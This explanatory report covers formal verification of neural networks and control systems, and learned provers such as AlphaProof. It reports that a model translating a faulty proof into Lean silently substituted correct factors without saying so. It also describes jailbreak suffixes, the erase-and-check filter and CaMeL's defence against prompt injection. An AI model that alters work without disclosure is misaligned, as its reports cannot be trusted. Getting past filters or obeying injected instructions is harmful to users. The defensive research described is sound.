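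CLIPPER applies branch and bound to the whole loop. It unrolls all the time steps into one large graph in which the network and the plant alternate, and puts linear bounds on the plant's nonlinear equations, as CROWN does for a ReLU. When the bounds are too loose, it can split a neuron, as an ordinary verifier would, or split the plant's state at any time step. For example, it can analyze the runs in which a car is left of some line after three seconds separately from those in which it is right of the line.

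On these benchmarks, CLIPPER always split the state rather than a neuron. Only seven of the 500 neurons in the unicycle's controller were unstable in the first pass, so most of the looseness came from the plant. Better network verifiers alone would therefore help little with systems of this kind.

CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 problems, CORA eight and immrax seven. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true requirements and computed reachable sets for the four false ones, but failed on the quadrotor and docking problems. It describes sets as boxes aligned with the coordinate axes, which probably explains why CORA was faster on the unicycle and the navigation robot, whose headings change. Akinwande and colleagues ran this comparison themselves and had to modify CROWN-Reach for discrete time, but they checked the rival tools' settings against those from the competition.

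### Proofs that cover all future time

A reachability proof normally ends after a fixed number of steps. A barrier function avoids this limit by separating the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. It is a function h that satisfies three conditions:

h(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state

h(x) > 0 for every unsafe state

if h(x) ≤ 0, then h(next x) ≤ 0

The system starts where h is at most zero, and no step can take it out of that region, so it never becomes unsafe. In the earlier example with k = 0.5, suppose the aircraft starts within 5 metres of the centreline and the runway's edge is 10 metres from it. The function h(p) = |p| − 5 meets all three conditions, because an aircraft 5 metres from the centreline will be at most 0.7 × 5 + 0.5 = 4 metres from it after the next step.

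A Lyapunov function V shows that the system also approaches a target state x*. On a region around the target, it must satisfy

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(next x) < V(x) for every x other than x*

The region must consist of all states where V is at most some constant, so that the system cannot leave it while V is falling. In the example, V(p) = |p| is certain to fall only while |p| is above about 1.7, because nearer the centreline the camera's error can push the aircraft outwards. The proof therefore shows only that the aircraft approaches a strip around the centreline, not the centreline itself.

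A verifier can check these conditions with the query format it uses for robustness. For the barrier's third condition, it searches for a state x with h(x) ≤ 0 and h(next x) > 0. The query covers a single step, so no error builds up over time. But it must cover the whole region, which is usually much larger than one set in a reachability proof. Developers must also find a suitable function first, which they can do by training a second network to serve as h or V. The Lyapunov condition is hard to verify near the target, because V and its decrease both shrink to zero there and even tight bounds can't confirm the strict inequality. A common solution is to exclude a small ball around the target and prove only that the system reaches that ball.

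### Overruling an unverified network

When a network is too large to verify, engineers can put a simpler program, often called a shield, between it and the plant. The shield replaces any command that could lead to an unsafe state. In the example, the next position is 1.2p − u, where u is the steering command, and the shield keeps the aircraft within 5 metres of the centreline. At p = 4, it accepts commands between −0.2 and 9.8. If the network outputs −1, which would take the aircraft to 5.8 metres, the shield sends −0.2 instead. The safety proof now concerns the shield and the plant, so it holds whatever the network outputs.

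The shield must always have a safe command available. If the steering can move the aircraft by at most 0.5 metres a second, an aircraft 5 metres off will drift to at least 5.5 metres whatever the shield does. The steering can cancel the drift only within 2.5 metres, so the shield has to act much earlier and will overrule the network more often.

A shield also needs accurate information about the true state. If its only source for p is the same camera network the controller uses, a wrong estimate affects both the shield and the controller. In practice, the shield needs either an independent measurement, such as satellite positioning, or a margin large enough to cover the estimate's largest error.

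A monitor checks whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold, for example whether the picture from an aircraft's camera resembles the pictures the proof covered. If they don't hold, the monitor can hand control to a simpler system or stop the aircraft. Monitors for measured quantities can be exact, but those for pictures are usually statistical, so they will miss some unfamiliar scenes and raise false alarms on some familiar ones.

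### A taxiing aircraft with an artificial camera

For a controller that uses pictures, the loop contains a step that nobody can write as an equation, from the aircraft's position to what the camera sees. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a network that generates pictures. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.)

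The plant is a Cessna 208B that taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. A network reads the picture and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ. If p̂ and θ̂ are these estimates, the steering angle is φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂, and the aircraft moves according to

next p = p + v·Δt·sin θ

next θ = θ + (v/L)·Δt·tan φ

where v is the speed, Δt is the time step and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, also 5 metres.

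The generator, like the one in the LinearizeNN benchmark, takes p, θ and two extra numbers for details such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. The generator and controller together form one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues divided the range of p and θ into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the extra numbers. They then used the equations to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next.

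If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrinks to a small region near the centreline and stops changing after 16 seconds. Every step from this region leads back into it, so the aircraft never leaves it, a guarantee similar to the one a barrier function gives. The analysis also proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large range of starting states. It was inconclusive for some states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

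These results again cover only the pictures the generator can produce. The generator learned from 10,000 flight-simulator pictures of a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Other weather and times of day were left for future work. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists two simplifications that made the proof feasible. The colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels became grey ones of 8 by 16, and a smaller network imitated the original generator. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers after seeing that extreme values produced odd pictures.

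To test the generator, they used a verifier to find the closest generated picture to each training picture. The match was usually good but not exact, so the proof doesn't strictly cover even the training pictures. To close this gap, they would have to show that the steering stays within the computed limits for every picture within that distance of a generated one. The proof also assumes equations for the aircraft that leave out wind, tyre slip and changes of speed.

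In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) built a better substitute for the camera. The substitute's extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so a user can tell which conditions a proof covers. For taxiing, a version with 50,000 parameters reproduced unseen simulator pictures more accurately than the original generator, which has 2.76 million. They did not repeat the taxiing proof, and they state that no formal guarantee relates the substitute to the real camera.

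They did verify an emergency braking system, in which a camera network estimates the distance to an obstacle. An earlier analysis had left 3,868 of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed undecided. The new procedure, which also works backwards from the crash, settled all of them using the same picture generator. It proved 6,536 combinations safe and found crashes in the other 3,464, which took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. The network probably doesn't cause most of these crashes. At full braking the modelled vehicle slows by 7.93 metres per second squared, so no controller could stop it in time in about 32% of the tested range.

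With colour pictures, the procedure settled just over 80% of the cells in 550 hours. This required replacing the benchmark's attention-based network with a convolutional one, because attention is harder to bound.

### What approval bodies ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second edition of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA suggests formal methods as one way to show that a trained model is stable and robust, but doesn't require them. It does ask for explanations, both for the engineers and investigators who study a system and for its users. In November 2025 EASA turned this work into a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026.

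SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing aviation products that contain machine learning. It covers models whose training ends before they enter service. It was still a draft at the end of 2025.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The standard is voluntary, so a proof that follows it is not permission to operate.

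The EU's AI Act takes a broader approach. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers may have to address. It also allows developers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, a role that shields and monitors can fill. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions, such as a refused loan, a right to a meaningful explanation. None of these articles mentions formal proof, and an explanation can satisfy them without providing the guarantees of an abductive explanation.

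An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month. It delayed the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act mostly does not apply directly to aircraft, but EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write aviation rules on AI.

Two prominent aviation examples of network verification come from research, not from the approval of a network in service. In 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint study of formal methods, using a network that estimates remaining life, like those Collins supplied to the verification competition. The ACAS Xu networks came from research on compressing the system's large score tables, but the published industry standard uses the tables themselves.

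## What machine learning gives to formal methods

Formal tools spend much of their time searching for a good case split, an invariant or the next step of a proof. A learned program can shorten the search by guessing, and a sound checker can then test each guess. Similarly, finding two numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some trial and error, but one multiplication confirms 89 × 97. Because the checker rejects wrong guesses, a mistake wastes only time, so formal tools can use language models that often make mistakes.

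If the learned program finds no proof, the statement may still be true. The checker also can't tell whether a statement is the one people meant to make, so it accepts any valid proof of the wrong statement. This problem has become more pressing as learned provers have improved.

### Learned choices in a search

Choosing the next case split is the simplest job to give a learned program. A SAT solver, the kind of logic solver whose clause learning NeuralSAT adapts, can split cases in any order and still reach a correct answer, so a bad choice can only slow it down. In 2019, Daniel Selsam and Nikolaj Bjørner trained a network to predict which variables appear in an unsatisfiable core, a set of conditions that contradict one another. They periodically replaced the solver MiniSat's ranking of variables with the network's predictions. The modified solver solved 10% more problems from the 2018 SAT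 competition within the usual limit of 5,000 seconds.

Jingyue Lu and Pawan Kumar did something similar for network verifiers in 2020. Their network takes the layers and bounds of the network being verified as input and picks which ReLU to split. On several convolutional networks, it roughly halved the number of branches and the running time compared with the best hand-designed rule of the time. The leading verifiers still mostly use hand-designed rules, probably in part because a prediction has to take less time than the work it saves, which is difficult when a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at once.

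### From verifying networks to general optimisation

The fast bounds that researchers developed for neural networks are now useful for problems that contain no network. Engineers who plan a water system, for example, may need the smallest value of a cost f0(x) over a box of possible designs, subject to constraints f1(x) ≤ 0, f2(x) ≤ 0 and so on. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, solve such problems with linear bound propagation on a graphics processor, the method behind α,β-CROWN. (One of them, Huan Zhang, also leads the development of α,β-CROWN.)

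A verifier can't do this unaided. Suppose the task is to find the smallest x between 0 and 1 that satisfies x ≥ ½. A bound on x alone is 0 for every box that contains 0, however small the box, so branch and bound never discards that box. GEAR instead bounds

x + λ(½ − x), for some λ of zero or more

With λ = 1 the sum is ½ everywhere, which is the exact answer. GEAR tunes λ by gradient steps, much as β-CROWN tunes β. A separate gradient search proposes designs, and GEAR accepts one only after checking it against the original constraints.

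On 505 standard problems with a limit of 180 seconds each, GEAR solved 421, the commercial solver Gurobi 401 and the open-source solver SCIP 364. GEAR solved 16 problems that none of the six other global solvers could, all of which involved exponentials, logarithms or trigonometric functions. Together, the other six solved 427, including 22 that GEAR did not. GEAR solved no problem with more than 1,000 variables, and on easy problems it took seconds, while the fastest solvers took hundredths of a second.

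On its own, the borrowed method, an ordinary verification pipeline with bound propagation and a PGD attack, solved none of the 505 problems because it does not keep a valid design to return. Adding preprocessing and conventional CPU components raised the total to 219. The new search, bounds and branching rule added 202 more.

### Neural networks as certificates

A learned program can also supply the central object of a proof, such as the barrier and Lyapunov functions of the previous section or a ranking function. A ranking function assigns each state of a system a nonnegative number that must fall by at least 1 at every step until some desired event happens. Since the number can't fall below zero, the event must eventually happen.

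Suppose a counter c on a chip starts at 0, rises by 1 at each tick and signals "done" at 15. The function V = 15 − c is a ranking function. A developer who doesn't know it can train a small network V on sample runs by minimising the total, over all steps before "done", of

max(0, V(next state) − V(state) + 1)

A total of zero means that V falls fast enough on every sampled step. A solver then searches all possible steps, including unsampled ones, for one on which V doesn't fall fast enough. If the chip also has a reset button that none of the sample runs used, the solver might find the step from c = 7 back to c = 0, on which V rises from 8 to 15. The developer can add that step to the training data and try again. If someone can keep pressing reset forever, the requirement is false and training cannot produce a ranking function.

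*Neural Model Checking* (2024) applies this idea to hardware designs written in SystemVerilog. It checks requirements about events over time, such as "every request eventually gets a reply". The networks are tiny and quantised, meaning they calculate with a limited set of numbers. Off-the-shelf solvers can therefore analyse their arithmetic exactly, which avoids the rounding problems of ordinary network verifiers. The method scaled better than traditional symbolic model checking on a range of designs. The solvers' final check took most of the computing time, so faster training would not help much.

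### Loop invariants

To prove that a program with a loop is correct, a verifier needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass through the loop. Take a program that starts with i = 0 and s = 0, and repeats "add 2 to s and 1 to i" while i < n. If n ≥ 0, s should equal 2n at the end. A proposed invariant must hold at the start, each pass must preserve it, and together with the condition that ends the loop (here, i ≥ n) it must imply the result. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) uses a logical solver to check these three requirements.

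A language model might propose s = 2i. This holds at the start, and each pass preserves it, but it doesn't rule out a final state with n = 3, i = 5 and s = 10. The solver returns that state as a counterexample, and the model can use it to propose "s = 2i and i ≤ n", which passes all three checks. With OpenAI's o3-mini among its models, this method solved every problem in Code2Inv, a standard collection of small programs.

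*LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) reports less favourable results. Language models succeeded in at most 78% of cases when writing an invariant from scratch, and in at most 16% when repairing a wrong one. The study included GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but the low repair rate is still a concern because the loop depends on the model making good use of counterexamples.

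An invariant can also be correct but contribute nothing to the proof, like "i ≥ 0" in the example. *Quokka* (2025) therefore measures whether a proposed invariant makes the whole verification faster, counting the time spent checking the invariant. The way an invariant is written can affect speed too. In one case from *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026), a language model rewrote a long list of cases as a compact range, and verification became 3.47 times faster.

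### Proofs in Lean

Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A user builds a proof with commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. For example, to prove that some prime is larger than n, a good first step is to name the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof, regardless of how the user found the tactics.

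*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, including Kohli, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that uses a trained network to guide its search for proofs. Given the current state of a proof, the network, which has 3 billion parameters, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps are needed. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean and spends most effort on the promising branches. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the search must prove them all, and the part with the longest proof determines the estimate of the steps remaining.

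AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300,000 steps of human proofs. It then trained on its own proof attempts, using Lean to check which ones succeeded. Humans had written far too few formal problems for this, so another language model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations may have been wrong, but this hardly matters for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

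At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Combined with a separate geometry system, it reached a silver-medal score, though the computation took days. For very hard problems, AlphaProof generates variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before returning to the original. On two sets of competition problems, this method solved 15 percentage points more of the problems than a 12-hour search on one of Google's AI chips, but it took hundreds of chip-days per problem.

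Competitions have since become too easy to show which of the best systems is strongest. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that one system solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, and two others solved all 12. So developers have moved on to open problems.

AlphaProof Nexus, the successor to AlphaProof, keeps a collection of proof sketches, which are Lean files with gaps. Language models rewrite the sketches and can send individual gaps to AlphaProof. The search ends when a sketch has no gaps and passes a final validation. According to *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), the system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

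Those success rates are about 3% and 9%, and the developers concede that most Erdős problems remained out of reach, in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. The elaborate design is not essential, since their simplest agent also solved problems when it had a large enough budget. A rival system described in *h1* (2026) solved five of six Erdős questions chosen from the Nexus results. On the sixth, every attempt ran into Lean's time limits.

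### OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI mostly starts from ordinary mathematical writing and then translates it into Lean. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. A model found the solutions using roughly $2,000 worth of tokens in total. People used the same model to write up the arguments, and it then formalised each one in Lean.

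On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI's answer is no, because a flow that starts out smooth can break down in finite time. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the solution took AI agents about 88 hours and the Lean version another 17.

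The largest release followed on 6 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes 722 manuscripts on 372 families of results, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Lean's kernel rejects a proof that depends on a sign error, but only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

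That share was still about 42% in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the unformalised proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. A Lean version also doesn't show that a result is new or interesting. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

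In late October OpenAI claimed three more major results. It published the model's output for two. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, it withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory (a framework in physics), while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders cannot verify that claim until they can examine the proof or a Lean version of it.

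### Programs with proofs

A verified program consists of code, a specification and a proof (*AlgoVeri*, 2026). In Dafny and Verus, two languages for verified programming, the programmer adds annotations such as invariants, and a solver fills in the rest of the proof. Lean usually needs an explicit proof. A language model can write all three parts, using the verifier's error messages as feedback.

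Writing verified programs is much harder than writing code alone. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) puts the success rate of frontier models on ordinary LeetCode-style programming puzzles at 60% to 90%. On VeriContest, a benchmark that requires verified programs in Rust, the best published rate for such puzzles was 5.51%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The paper's own system, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and several rounds of repair, succeeded in 7.79% of attempts. Vempaty and colleagues note that these two results come from different procedures, so the gap doesn't show which system is better.

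Newer benchmarks use more realistic code. *P³* (2026) introduces Lean4Commit0, whose tasks come from real software libraries on GitHub. Of the eight benchmarks it compares, including its own, only two also require the model to write the specification. The other six supply one, so a high score on them would not show that a model can work out what a user wants.

### A checked proof of the wrong statement

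Vempaty and colleagues show that a program can pass verification without doing what it should. Their example is a program meant to return the largest number in a list. If the specification only requires the result to be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 satisfies it, and the verifier Dafny will correctly report success.

To measure the problem, they also reproduced an earlier method in which a language model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes a program in Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. On a standard set of programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition on the result, so Dafny had proved little more than that they would finish without certain errors. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to a separately written specification. The 1.9% figure overstates the problem, because a programmer can also write a good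 condition directly into the program.

In their own system, every verified program must refer to such a specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs in one Rust benchmark and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools are correct, the usual cause would be a specification that didn't capture the task.

A specification can be too weak or too strong. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) uses the task of finding the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, with −1 as the answer if there is none. Counting from 0, the answer for 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 is 1. A formula that also allows −1 for this list is too weak, and a program that wrongly returns −1 could pass. A formula that always requires such a position is too strong, because no program can satisfy it on a rising list. A failed proof tends to reveal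 an overly strong formula, whereas a formula that is too weak makes the proof easier.

Even benchmarks written by experts contain mistranslations. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a widely used collection of competition problems. More capable models still mistranslate. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a requirement and a faulty C program. A faithful specification should make verification fail. GPT-5.5's specifications did so most often, but only about a third of those that did were correct. With the rest, verification failed for other reasons, such as an error in the specification itself.

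### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

Lean can accept a translated proof even when the written original is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the formula as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the translation, but its check did not cover the proof the user had written.

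Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean statement needs five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and Hansen told the Hindustan Times that the Lean code probably does describe a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If the final theorem in Lean is the intended one, mathematicians can rely on it, but they still have to check the paper's intermediate results in the usual way.

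Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Like the hardness result for ReLU networks, this is a worst-case result. It rules out a perfect general translator but doesn't show how often a translator will misread an ordinary theorem.

### Catching errors in the statement

No program can fully check a translation, because only the user knows what they meant, but partial checks can catch many errors. The check that takes the least computation tests whether the program's stated conditions refer to the specification at all. Vempaty and colleagues run it in under a hundredth of a second, but it would not catch a specification that is always true.

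Another check, which VeriContest includes, is to turn the specification into a program and run it on known right and wrong answers. For the list 5, 3, 7, the specification "at least zero" accepts the wrong answer 0, so the test shows that the specification is too weak. The test catches a weak specification only if somebody has thought of a wrong answer that the specification accepts. For mathematical statements, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recommends an automatic search for counterexamples, since a mistranslated theorem is often false.

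A review of 300 problems in *AuXSpec* (2026) shows that people are still needed to check specifications. Each problem came with a formal specification and an executable version of it. The specification was wrong in 14 problems, and human reviewers alone found the error in nine of them. All nine already had a valid proof that the executable version matched the specification, but both versions were wrong in the same way. Reviewers also missed some errors that emerged only when somebody tried to prove the program correct.

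Reviewers of a formalised theorem have much less to read than the full proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised seven theorems from two research papers in about 27,000 lines of Lean. The system received the seven target statements in a separate file. A mathematician who trusts Lean's kernel to check the proofs can read only those statements and the definitions they use.

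## Large language models and the dispute over guarantees

Language models can now write proofs that a small program can check, but researchers have proved very little about the models themselves. A network verifier needs a set of inputs around a starting point, layers whose values it can bound tightly, and a formula for a wrong output. All three are hard to supply for a language model.

### Why text is harder than pictures

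A photograph looks the same after every pixel changes by one brightness step, but no change to a text is that small. Inserting "not" into an instruction reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. The number of variants also grows fast. If each word of a 20-word sentence has four acceptable synonyms, the sentence has 5^20 versions, or about 95 trillion. The safeNLP benchmark encloses such variants in a box of vectors, which also contains vectors that correspond to no sentence.

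Transformers, the networks behind language models, are hard to bound because of their attention layers. Attention multiplies varying quantities to give each position in the text a score. It turns the scores s1, s2 and so on into weights that add up to 1, the first of which is

e^(s1) / (e^(s1) + e^(s2) + …)

and then averages the positions' values with these weights. Suppose there are two positions, both with the value 10, and each score can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The average is always 10. But each weight can lie between 0.12 and 0.88, so intervals that treat the weights as unrelated put the average between 2.4 and 17.6. Linear bounds reduce this kind of error but rarely remove it, and later layers can enlarge it.

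A classifier picks one class from a fixed list, whereas a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A 500-token answer is therefore a closed loop with 500 steps. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2500 possible answers of that length, and nobody has a formula that separates the good ones from the bad. Whether an answer is good can also depend on who receives it, since the same instructions for opening a lock can help a tenant who has lost the key or a burglar.

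The ViT benchmark in the 2025 verification competition shows how small a transformer must be for a verifier to handle the whole network. Kaulen and colleagues list two image transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. One has two layers and splits each image into four patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. The α,β-CROWN team also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by the spread of the current values, with batch normalisation, which divides by constants once training is over. Even so, the team's verifier left many problems undecided. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers and over five million times as many parameters, and can read about 128,000 tokens. Other benchmarks include larger networks with transformer parts, but only four or five numbers vary in their specifications.

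### Word changes and added text

The safeNLP proofs cover only a small classifier, not Sentence-BERT, the much larger network that turns each sentence into the numbers the classifier takes as input.

In 2019 Robin Jia and colleagues wrote a specification in terms of word substitutions. They gave each word a list of similar words, enclosed the vectors for that list in a box, and used interval bounds to train small networks on all the boxes at once. A proof then covers every combination of the listed substitutes. On film reviews, these networks were 75% accurate under an attack that searched for damaging substitutes, compared with 8% for networks trained in the ordinary way. The guarantee doesn't cover added, deleted or reordered words, and a listed substitute can change the meaning of some sentences.

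In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues found a guarantee for filters that block harmful requests to a chatbot. It requires no bounds on the network. Attackers can sometimes get past such a filter by adding a string of nonsense to the end of a request. The erase-and-check method runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version as harmful. If the attacker added at most 20 tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so if the filter flags the original, the method also blocks the altered prompt.

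With Llama 2 as the filter, the guarantee held for 93% of the harmful prompts in the test, and 94% of the harmless ones got through. But an attacker who rewords the request avoids the guarantee, because no version then contains the original text.

### Failure rates over a stated set of prompts

Statistical certificates work for a model of any size because they use only its answers. A tester chooses a probability distribution over prompts, draws n prompts independently and checks each answer. If there are no failures, then with confidence 1 − α the failure rate over that distribution is at most

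1 − α^(1/n)

If a language model answers 3,000 randomly sampled prompts without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on such prompts is at most about 0.1%. A service that answers ten million similar prompts a day could still fail up to 10,000 times a day, and lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million prompts without a failure. A judge, often another language model, also has to check the answers. If it misses half of the failures, the true limit is twice as high.

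Conformal prediction is a related method. Suppose a tester scores a model's answers to 999 prompts and notes the 990th-lowest score. The answer to the next prompt from the same distribution has at least a 99% probability of scoring no higher than that, averaged over all the samples the tester might have drawn. Kaulen and colleagues report that the verifier NNV now includes a method of this kind for networks too large for its usual proofs.

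Neither certificate covers attacks, because attackers don't choose prompts at random. A sample of 3,000 prompts would almost certainly miss a trick that appears in one prompt in a billion, but an attacker who knows the trick can use it every time. Isha Chaudhary and colleagues partly addressed this in 2024, when they certified language models for bias. Some of their distributions put variants of known jailbreaks (texts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) before each prompt. The resulting limit covers random variants of those jailbreaks but not new kinds of jailbreak.

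### Rules on an agent's actions

Engineers can prove stronger statements about an agent, a language model that acts through tools such as email, if they restrict its actions and leave the model alone. This works like the shield for the taxiing aircraft. Suppose a small program sits between an office agent and its tools. It sets c to 1 when the agent opens a confidential file, never resets it, and permits an email only if

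c = 0, or the address is inside the company

The agent therefore sends no email outside the company after opening a confidential file. The proof holds for any model and any prompt because it concerns only the small program. But it assumes the files are labeled correctly and every email passes through the program. The agent could still leak the secret through a calendar invitation or a shared document, or do damage inside the company.

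CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies such rules to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model processes the untrusted text but cannot call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before every action. On a standard set of agent tasks, an agent using CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Hidden text can no longer change which steps the program takes, but it can still supply false information, such as a wrong price in a summary.

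### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to prove statements about outcomes in the world, which rules on actions don't specify. Its 17 authors include Seshia and Wing, whose work on verification appeared earlier in this report, and Christian Szegedy, whose team first reported adversarial examples.

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces the guarantee. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

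for every world model M under consideration, P(violation according to M) ≤ δ

where δ is the highest risk that society accepts. For the taxiing aircraft, M would cover the aircraft's motion and what its camera sees, and a violation would be leaving the runway. The guarantee doesn't depend on how developers built the AI system or on whether anybody can interpret it.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its restrictions within a day of its release. The researchers also consider a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, and infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is three failures per million miles. But even a correct limit could stop holding if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

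They rank possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide.

| Part | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
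| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated attacks that also use the system's internal values | 10: a sound limit on the risk, with a proof people can read |

They count only verifier levels 8 to 10 as strong. The image generator in the taxiing proof is a level 1 world model, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, so the proof would have a weak part even with a perfect verifier.

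The proposal appeals to people who worry about AI systems more capable than their makers. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that even a very intelligent system cannot prove a mathematical falsehood, and that proofs take little computation to check. An untrusted AI could therefore write a plan and a proof that it is safe, and the plan would run only if a simple gatekeeper program accepted the proof. But the proof applies to the real world only if the world model it relies on is accurate.

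### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice, the £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and will end in late 2027. The original plan had three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning for the gatekeeper system, and applications in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) announced that nine UK teams would work on the applications.

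ARIA then cancelled the £18 million machine-learning strand. In ARIA's November interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that new AI models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations. He thought many of the abilities the programme needed would arrive without its help, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems, but allowed the nine existing projects to finish.

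Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that a timely international agreement to run powerful AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI agents to build verified software and, later, verified physical systems. The £18 million has gone to the tools.

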